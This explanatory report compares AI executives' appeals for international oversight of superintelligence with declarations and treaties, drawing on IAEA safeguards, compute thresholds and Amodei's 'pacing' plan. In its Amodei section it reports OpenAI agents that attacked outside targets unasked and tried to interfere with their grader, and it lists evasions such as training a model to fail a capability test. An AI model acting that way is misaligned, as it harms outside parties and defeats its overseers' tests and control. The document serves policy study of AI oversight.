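# AI Executives' Calls for International Cooperation on Superintelligence, Compared with Formal Agreements

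## The difference between an appeal, a declaration and a treaty

Since 2023 the heads of leading AI companies, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, have asked governments to cooperate on the risks of AI systems that could surpass human abilities and escape human control. In September 2026 their appeals reached the UN Security Council. Over the same years governments have issued summit declarations, accepted promises from companies, set up a channel between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and concluded a binding convention. These differ greatly in what they oblige anyone to do, although people loosely call them all "agreements". A speech to the Security Council obliges nobody to act, but a treaty can bind a state even after its government has changed its mind.

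### Superintelligence and frontier AI

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Developers define the word slightly differently but typically mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

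Executives warn of loss of control, in which a system much more capable than its makers pursues aims they did not intend and they cannot correct it or switch it off. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones, adds to the worry because capabilities could then rise faster than people can test them. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over such a process if nothing constrains it.

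US government documents use the similar term "Super Intelligence" much more broadly. An executive order of 29 September 2026 made it the official name for AI in general. The order uses the existing definition of AI in US law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to achieve objectives set by humans. This includes programs that recommend films. The order changed the name but not the scope of existing statutes, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

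Members of Congress still use "superintelligence" in its narrow sense. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would seem to ban even film recommendations if read with the executive order's definition. Spelling usually shows which sense a writer intends, since the industry writes one word and the order uses two capitalised ones. Dates are less reliable because the White House has applied the new name retroactively, for example to a policy framework from March 2026 (Inside the Suits, 2026, *The government stops saying AI*).

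### From appeal to treaty

An appeal is a public request to governments by a person or a company. It creates no duty for anyone, including the person who makes it, so an executive who asks for a worldwide limit on AI training remains free to train larger models.

In a voluntary commitment, a company promises something about its own conduct, such as letting outsiders test a model before release. No law enforces the promise itself. A company that drops it may damage its reputation or lose the goodwill of the government that asked for it, and how much that matters depends on how much the company needs them.

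A declaration is a text that governments adopt to state shared aims without legal obligation. A well-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which states from both sides of the Cold War set out principles for their relations. They specified that the text could not be registered with the UN as a treaty, to make clear that it was not legally binding (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, *The Concept of Legalization*, 2000). If a state ignores a declaration, other governments can criticize it and apply political pressure, but they have no legal claim. Declarations can still lead to binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, but states later turned much of its content into legal obligations in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

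A treaty binds the states that join it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the basic rules for making and keeping treaties, defines a treaty in Article 2 as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". (International organisations can also conclude treaties, but the 1969 rules cover only those between states.) A document's title is therefore a poor guide to whether it is binding. The first binding treaty on AI, from the Council of Europe, is called a "framework convention", and other treaties are called protocols, charters or accords, but non-binding documents can have any of these names too.

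An agreement is legally binding if the parties intended to create legal obligations. According to Abbott and colleagues, the usual signs of this intent are the language of obligation, provisions on ratification and entry into force, and registration with the UN. Where the signs are unclear, lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, so governments that want to avoid obligations often disclaim them explicitly. For example, the full title of a 1992 text on forests begins "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles".

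The central rule of treaty law is *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state cannot excuse a breach by citing its own domestic law. No world police force enforces these rules, but an injured state can demand reparation and, if it gets none, take proportionate measures of its own, such as withdrawing a trade concession of equal value.

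States usually join a large treaty in stages. Negotiators first adopt a text, which at an international conference normally takes two thirds of the states present and voting. Representatives then sign it. A signature is enough to bind a state to some treaties, but many also require ratification, the formal act by which a state that has signed agrees to be bound. Governments often need approval at home before they can ratify. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must consent. Finally, the treaty enters into force, when its obligations begin to apply, on the date or under the conditions set in the text.

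Suppose that ten states sign an AI treaty that enters into force with the fifth ratification. After four ratifications, its terms bind no state. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, each signatory must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The fifth ratification brings the treaty into force only for the five states that have ratified it. If the companies that train the most capable models are all based in the other five, the treaty will be in force without restricting those companies.

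These stages can take years. Negotiators completed the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, but it didn't enter into force until January 1980. The United States has signed but never ratified the convention, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which arises from the settled practice of states.

When joining a treaty, a state can attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose. Most arms control agreements also allow a party to withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

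### How a treaty reaches a company

An AI company cannot normally be party to a treaty. Under Article 6 of the Vienna Convention, every state has the capacity to conclude treaties. Article 3 allows for agreements with other "subjects of international law", which include international organisations but not ordinary businesses.

A treaty applies to companies through national law. A state that has agreed by treaty to limit AI training must impose the limit on companies within its jurisdiction through a new or existing statute, which its own regulators and courts then enforce. Proposals now before the US Congress suggest what such a statute could contain, although they do not implement a treaty. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would give the government power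 to block dangerous models.

If a legislature never passes the statute needed to apply a treaty to companies, the state has broken the treaty, but a company that ignores the treaty has broken no law. National law also can't reach every competitor. A US statute can restrain a laboratory in California without restraining its competitor in Beijing, which helps to explain why executives appeal to governments as a group.

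### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether a text is a treaty or a declaration is only part of what makes it strong or weak. Abbott and colleagues, a group of political scientists and lawyers, proposed three measures, each of them a matter of degree:

- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties.
- **Precision** is how clearly the rule defines the conduct that it requires, permits or forbids.
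- **Delegation** is how much authority the parties have given to a third party, such as a court or an international agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

Three invented clauses show how the measures work. The second contains a limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps commonly counted to measure the computing used to train a model. The two clauses with "shall" belong to hypothetical treaties that are in force.

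| Invented clause | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "States should cooperate on AI safety." | Low | Low | Low |
| "Each party shall prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and shall admit the agency's inspectors, whose findings are final." | High | High | High |
| "Each party shall take appropriate measures, in light of its national circumstances, to keep advanced AI under human control." | High | Low | Low |

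A government could satisfy the clause on cooperation by doing almost nothing. The word "should" expresses a wish. A government that sent one official to one conference could say that it had cooperated, and nobody would have the authority to rule otherwise.

An outsider can check the training limit by comparing the size of a training run with the number in the text. But a company might split one run into two, each just under the limit, or train a model to the limit and then continue with a second round of training under another name. A careful drafter would address these cases in the text. Inspectors can rule on any the drafter missed, which is a large part of the value of delegation.

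The clause on "appropriate measures" is binding but imprecise. A state that ignored it completely would break international law, but it is hard to name anything less that would clearly be a breach. Since no court or agency has a say, each government decides for itself what is appropriate. According to Abbott and colleagues, vague rules between states are usually interpreted by the same actors whose conduct they are supposed to govern. Real treaties contain many such clauses. The 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer imposed binding obligations, but mostly in general language that urged states to act. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament but sets no date by which the talks must produce anything.

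A text can also be precise without being binding. The training limit, for example, could keep its figure of 10²⁷ but appear without the inspectors in a summit declaration that opens by disclaiming any legal obligation. Everyone would still know exactly what the governments had said they would do, but no state could bring a claim if one of them did otherwise. The Helsinki Final Act was moderately precise and deliberately non-binding. Such texts can work when each government is willing to comply as long as the others do. They also suit subjects on which a binding promise would be politically impossible.

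Precision sometimes reduces delegation. A loose rule gives a strong court a great deal of power, as in the early competition law of the European Economic Community, where judges and officials built a detailed body of law out of broad phrases. At the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to leave the court less discretion. A later article, *The Concept of International Delegation*, notes more generally that high precision may indicate low delegation. So the clause on "appropriate measures" would be quite strong if the treaty also let an international agency decide which measures were appropriate.

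None of the three measures shows how much a rule changes behaviour. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A precise speed limit of 55 would not slow them, while a sign reading "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40. Similarly, a binding and fully inspected limit on training would have no effect if it were above the largest run that any company planned. It is also uncertain how much legal obligation matters in practice without a strong court or agency to back it. Abbott and colleagues left that question to further research, noting only that states choose their wording with great care, which suggests that states believe legal obligation matters.

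Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that governments often have reasons to prefer a weaker form of agreement. When governments disagree about the right rules, or want to keep their freedom of action, a vague or non-binding text may be the most they can all accept. Such a text may also lead to a stricter one. Two years after the loosely worded ozone convention of 1985, states added the Montreal Protocol, with precise and binding rules on the substances that damage the ozone layer. This is encouraging for people who want AI declarations to become law, but other regimes developed differently. International rules on whaling stayed at about the same level of legalization for decades, and exchange-rate rules became looser when governments moved from fixed to floating rates.

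## OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international superintelligence agency

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and its then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, called for an international authority that could inspect the world's most advanced AI projects. In a short post, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they wrote that it was conceivable that within ten years AI systems would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that because such systems might threaten humanity's survival, the world could not wait for something to go wrong before acting.

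OpenAI's post was only an appeal, but in it the company asked governments to delegate a great deal of authority to a new international agency. OpenAI modeled the proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

### What Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed

The three wanted the leading developers to coordinate so that safety work could keep up and society could absorb the new systems. Major governments could set up a project that many existing projects would join, or everyone could agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. They did not suggest a rate or a way to measure it.

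The new organisation, an authority similar to the IAEA, would oversee any project above a set threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely a company deployed a system and set the level of security around it. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find the projects above the threshold.

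Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits of this kind. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. This made the proposal easier to accept, since governments that disagree about censorship may still agree that nobody should lose control of a superintelligence. It also meant the agency would not have regulated any product OpenAI sold at the time. However, Altman did want some rules for nearer-term systems. A week earlier, he had asked the US Congress for a national agency to license large models, as Quartz reported in *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating*.

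Before the agency was created, companies could voluntarily adopt some of the measures it might one day require, and individual countries could then impose them. Altman and his co-authors did not explain how national rules would lead to international inspections, who would vote in the agency, or what would happen to a country that refused to admit its inspectors.

They also called for technical research on how to make a superintelligence safe, which they described as an open question. The agency would depend on the results, because inspectors can't test for compliance with safety standards until someone knows how to write them.

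The three did not want to stop development altogether, because they expected enormous benefits and thought a halt would be risky and difficult. Building superintelligence gets cheaper every year and more groups are trying, so a halt would take something like global surveillance and might fail even then.

The same facts are also a problem for an inspection agency, which must find every project above its threshold, including secret ones. The position is still coherent if inspection can still work after missing more projects than a ban could. Under a ban, one hidden project could become the most advanced in the world. Under inspection, the supervised developers keep working and would probably stay ahead of anyone working in secret with fewer chips. This defence is weaker if the agency holds the supervised developers back for long.

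### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, came into force in 1957. It tasked the agency with spreading peaceful nuclear technology while checking that recipients did not use it for weapons. Under the Statute alone, these checks, called safeguards, apply only where a state asks for them or accepts them as a condition of nuclear assistance.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, created the first general duty to accept safeguards. Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept them on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have no such duty, although each has volunteered some civilian sites.

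A state under safeguards declares what material it has and where. Inspectors then check the declaration much as an auditor checks a warehouse, by comparing the books with the stock:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 120 kg. According to its books, 380 kg should remain. If inspectors measure 377 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for, and the inspectors must judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. Seals and cameras guard against tampering between visits.

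The agency judges how much a gap matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
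| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

This accounting works only for material that a state has declared. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq checked the declared stocks while the government ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. The agency responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose whether to accept. Those that do must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. They must also admit inspectors to additional places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and let them take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

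When inspectors find a breach, the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can call on the government concerned to correct it. The Board also reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. It reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, and a state may withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea, which the Board reported in 1993, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

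### What an AI agency could count

An AI agency would need something to monitor, as nuclear inspectors monitor plutonium. Chips are the closest equivalent. They are physical objects, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large training run needs many of them and a lot of electricity.

One can work out a rough equivalent of the significant quantity. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that in practice, completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore occupy about 290,000 such chips for 100 days, which would be hard to hide.

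The same chips can answer customers' questions, forecast the weather or train a model that breaks the rules. An inspector can count the chips to learn what their owner could do with them, but needs records of the computations to learn how they were used. Companies guard these records closely. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) similarly contrasts enrichment plants, which inspectors can physically examine, with data centres, where outsiders see little of what happens.

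Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are a more natural thing to guard, because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. But the IAEA's accounting method does not work on weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the closing stock still matches the books. The copy is also easy to carry, since a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An agency could still inspect the security around the weights, which may be the most useful power that OpenAI proposed in 2023.

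Algorithms can spread through a published paper or an employee's memory. Improvements in them also undermine any limit on compute. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run of 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP could achieve what had once taken 10²⁷, and a limit fixed at 10²⁷ would allow it. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes much less. An agency could lower its compute limit each year, but it would have more and more sites to watch. At least one draft treaty on superintelligence nevertheless relies on compute thresholds. A threshold based on capability would not need to be lowered as algorithms improved, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until much of the training is over.

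A bigger obstacle is that the agency would most need to inspect the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, so an agency that copied its rules would exempt both countries. Both also have a veto in the Security Council.

An agency modelled on the IAEA would also lack some of the powers that OpenAI wanted. The IAEA verifies what states do with nuclear material, but it has no general authority to forbid enrichment or to decide when a company may sell a reactor. OpenAI wanted the agency to be able to restrict the deployment of AI systems, which is closer to the work of a national regulator that licenses aircraft or medicines.

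The analogy is better as evidence that rivals can accept a shared inspection agency. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA while they were building up their arsenals. The agency began with modest powers and gained more in 1970 and 1997. An AI agency could grow in the same way, although the IAEA's growth took forty years, which is a long time compared with the pace of AI development.

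### The extinction statement and Hassabis's research bodies

Eight days after OpenAI's post, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Sutskever, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, along with hundreds of researchers and other executives.

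The sentence was short so that people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. It contains no request for an agency or a law and does not specify who should act. It shows only that the heads of three competing companies publicly accepted the danger on which OpenAI had based its proposal.

Hassabis wanted to begin with research. International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* describes his call for international bodies like the IPCC, which reviews climate science for governments, and CERN, the European laboratory where many countries share particle accelerators. Neither body carries out inspections, but Hassabis suggested that an equivalent of the IAEA might follow one day to audit AI systems. Early in 2025 he combined these ideas, proposing a CERN-like project to do the most advanced research, an IAEA-like body to watch for unsafe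 projects elsewhere, and a sort of technical UN to give many countries a say in how to use the results.

A shared laboratory would make part of the inspectors' job easier. Scientists from the member countries would already be working on the most advanced systems and could see what they were, so inspectors would mainly have to check that nobody was running a competing project. But companies and governments would have to give up the lead each is trying to gain, which is probably why none has offered to.

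Hassabis was not optimistic about international rules. In February 2025 he said they were necessary but that countries seemed to be cooperating less, as with climate (Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025)). In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports that he replied "I think so," a conditional answer that commits him to little unless the other companies agree.

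### From an inspectorate to shared standards

OpenAI's emphasis had changed by July 2024, when Altman called for "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI", as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*. He still mentioned the IAEA, but as only one potential model, and suggested linking the AI safety institutes that several governments had founded. In 2025 the company concentrated on American leadership. According to a paper on its programme for foreign governments, the aim was a broad coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI", which is very different from an authority that inspects everyone's AI.

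OpenAI's 2023 post said that the world was "likely to eventually need" a body like the IAEA. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said more cautiously that the world "may need" one (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026)). In May, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed a body that the United States would lead and China could join. He said one way to build it was to connect the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with safety institutes abroad. White House officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026)).

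The fullest restatement came in June, when Altman and Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that there should "ultimately be an international organization" to help coordinate the leading AI efforts. They wanted the world to be able to slow frontier development when necessary, a more explicit aim than the yearly rate limit of 2023, but they did not mention inspections or audits. OpenAI filed to go public at about the same time, as Semafor noted in *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. The timing gave the company an extra reason to prefer limits that would also bind its competitors.

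In July Altman asked for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and give access to the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. This resembles the IAEA's original bargain, which offered nuclear technology in return for restraint. The offer could attract countries without advanced AI, but China would have less reason to join because it already has its own. Altman said the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs", but SiliconANGLE treats enforcement as an open question.

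Outside experts wanted more. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to include civil society in writing the standards and to make them enforceable. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argued for a global agency, saying AI was too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states.

Hassabis also proposed an American body that month, a standards organisation to which developers would submit frontier models 30 days before launch. It could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks (Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026)). He based it on FINRA, the self-regulatory body that supervises US stockbrokers under government oversight. The industry would provide most of the new body's funding. Testing would be voluntary at first and might later become a condition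 of selling in the United States. Hassabis thought global consensus could take too long, according to InternetUA's *Контроль за найпотужнішим ШІ* (2026).

He also rejected compute as the test for frontier AI and preferred regularly updated tests of what models can do, which deals with the problem of improving algorithms. But a check 30 days before launch comes after the company has built the model and may already be using it internally, where a loss of control could also begin. By August, Hassabis had stepped back from running Google DeepMind day to day and was promoting independent oversight to governments and other laboratories (Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026)).

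In September, OpenAI's formal requests were likewise for standards. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked for compatible international rules on measuring capabilities and on when development should slow or stop, but did not name an agency to apply them. He also supported mandatory national requirements, state laws in the meantime and voluntary industry standards. So OpenAI was still following the order it had set out in 2023, from companies to countries, but it left out the last step, an international inspectorate.

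The Information reported in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* that in October Altman privately described three possible futures to OpenAI's staff: an international regulator like the IAEA, a merger of the main laboratories, or one company so far ahead that it could stop the rest. He still leaned towards the regulator and opposed the single dominant company. But he also said that OpenAI must not fall behind while it waited for others to agree, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026).

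OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were meanwhile planning to launch their own frontier AI standards body around the end of the year. Huxiu reported that they disagreed about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Sending its own inspectors is central to the IAEA's work.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman returned to the subject of limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They asked AI laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each threshold. They also proposed a unit of measurement, which the 2023 post had lacked. The unit is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Laboratories could compare scores only if they all used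 the same text and kept it out of their training data, so somebody would have to maintain the test. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

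## Dario Amodei's 2026 plan to slow frontier AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He started from the problem of who would check limits on superintelligence, which Altman and Brockman left open two months later. He committed Anthropic to letting outside safety assessors work inside the company. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with their governments' support, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

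Amodei calls this approach "pacing." Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align each one (make it behave as intended) and guard it against misuse. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei has mostly opposed a pause, which would stop development for a while.

### From transparency to pacing

In January 2026, Amodei was asking for much less. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the risks of AI would require both voluntary action by companies and binding action by governments, which should intervene "as surgically as possible". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

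Until June, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that require developers to be open about their safety practices, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE. That month Amodei wrote that such laws were no longer enough. According to the technology news site The Decoder, his evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had disrupted cybersecurity around the world. He called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring on the other three dangers sooner.

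Amodei wrote in June that people needed to act "globally and collectively", and he worried that the first government measures were at least a year behind the technology. But Anthropic's detailed proposals, published as *Policy on the AI Exponential*, were mainly for US federal legislation.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI developers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase that Amodei took up in September. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in a blog post by Reece, 2026). According to the US think tank IFP, they wanted the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

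The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development, a weaker request than asking companies to slow down now. It is also easier to support, because someone who doubts that AI is dangerous today can still want the option of slowing down later. Leicht and Singer, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, noted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that the letter had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September.

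### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

Four days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of "gambling with our lives" in a post viewed 172 million times, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Amodei gave two other reasons for his change of mind.

The first is recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems had become better at building their successors. He thought recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that developers should pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

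The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets without being asked to and tried to interfere with the system grading them. Mowshowitz observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as further details emerged in August.

The agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries about the same behaviour in more capable systems. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is assuming that capabilities keep rising quickly while alignment stays about as poor as it was in the incident. Pacing is meant to ensure that alignment improves. He also thinks every frontier developer should act as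 if the incident had been its own, because less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

Amodei did not support slowing down in 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He still thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can do both, and researchers can learn from their failures. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

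The strength of this argument depends on whether lessons from today's models will apply to their successors. If 2023's models were too primitive for researchers to learn from them about 2026's, the same may be true of 2026's models and a superintelligence. Amodei's best answer is that the relevant behaviour has now appeared, so researchers can study actual deception and unwanted attacks, even if later systems are better at both.

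He also says that slowing down would give society more time to debate how to use AI. That reason does not depend on how advanced the models are, so it would have applied equally well in 2023.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic could take the first of Amodei's three steps alone, and it committed to doing so at once. Under this step, each frontier company would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. Amodei suggests METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as one possible evaluator.

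Leicht and Singer expect the evaluators to see internal models, logs, processes and communications. If a company promises to use a fifth of its research computing for safety, an evaluator who can read the computing logs and question the engineers has a good chance of finding out whether it kept the promise, while an outsider who can only use the finished model has no way to tell. The evaluators would also examine how a company trains its models, so they could notice a problem months before the kind of pre-launch test that Hassabis proposed in July.

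Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't remove them, but Anthropic invited its evaluators voluntarily. Amodei wants governments to require the same arrangement at other frontier companies, which would bring it much closer to the banking model.

Shultz (2026) criticized the essay in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* but supported this part, writing that Congress should require embedded evaluators. However, Shultz expected the evaluators to face obstacles inside the companies that the public might not hear about soon enough.

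### Limits agreed among companies in democracies

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors. Amodei argues that coordination would give companies more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", because each would keep roughly its place if they all slowed down together.

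Competition law exists partly to stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products, and a joint limit on new models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Leicht and Singer wrote that to support the plan, the US government would have to remove the legal barriers, write the companies' consensus into law so that none could defect, and eventually extend the approach to other countries. In September they saw little sign of this. President Trump had indicated that he was not interested, Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, and some people thought the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. Not every frontier developer supported the idea either, and one large defector could leave the world facing almost as much risk as before.

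The companies would also have to decide what to limit. Leicht and Singer mention model abilities, the allocation of computing power, and the division of resources between running current models and developing new ones. The invented limits below show how each approach might work and how a company might get round it.

| What the limit applies to | Invented limit | How a company might get round it |
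|---|---|---|
| Abilities | No model may score above 80% on an agreed test until evaluators approve its safeguards | Train the model to do badly on the test |
| Computing power | The largest training run may use at most twice as much compute as last year's | Find better algorithms that achieve more with the same compute |
| Division of resources | At most 40% of a company's compute may go to developing new models | Record development work as customer service |

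Embedded evaluators would help most with the last of these, because they could compare the company's records with what its engineers were doing. They might also notice if a company had trained a model to fail a test. The companies could improve their algorithms without breaking any rule, so they would have to keep agreeing on new compute limits.

Some critics don't want the companies to set the limits at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time.

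### Coordination with China

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side is complying. This wording could cover anything from a treaty to occasional talks. Amodei was more specific in a CBS News interview a few days later. Shultz reports that he thought the United States and China could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. Such a treaty would prohibit one use of AI but would not slow its development.

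Until the United States and China reach a broader agreement, Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allows, because he believes a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

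This limit could be tight. Suppose that American companies are 12 months ahead of Chinese companies and that both are moving at the same speed. If the Americans halve their speed, the Chinese catch up after 24 months. In that time the Americans make 12 months' worth of progress at the old rate, so they gain 12 months for safety work. If they cut their speed to a quarter, the Chinese catch up after 16 months, the Americans make 4 months' worth of progress, and the gain is again 12 months. However the companies spread out the slowdown, they cannot gain more time than their lead.

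Amodei hopes to gain a year or two by slowing down. If the American lead over China is shorter than that, American companies can gain that much time only if the lead grows or China slows down as well, and he wants to pursue both. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted better security at AI companies and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Anthropic had made a similar case in a paper on how competition with China might look in 2028, arguing that democracies already had a substantial lead in compute and mainly needed to avoid squandering it.

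The arithmetic is somewhat too pessimistic if Chinese companies do learn a lot from American models. They would have less to copy when the Americans slowed down, so they would slow down somewhat too.

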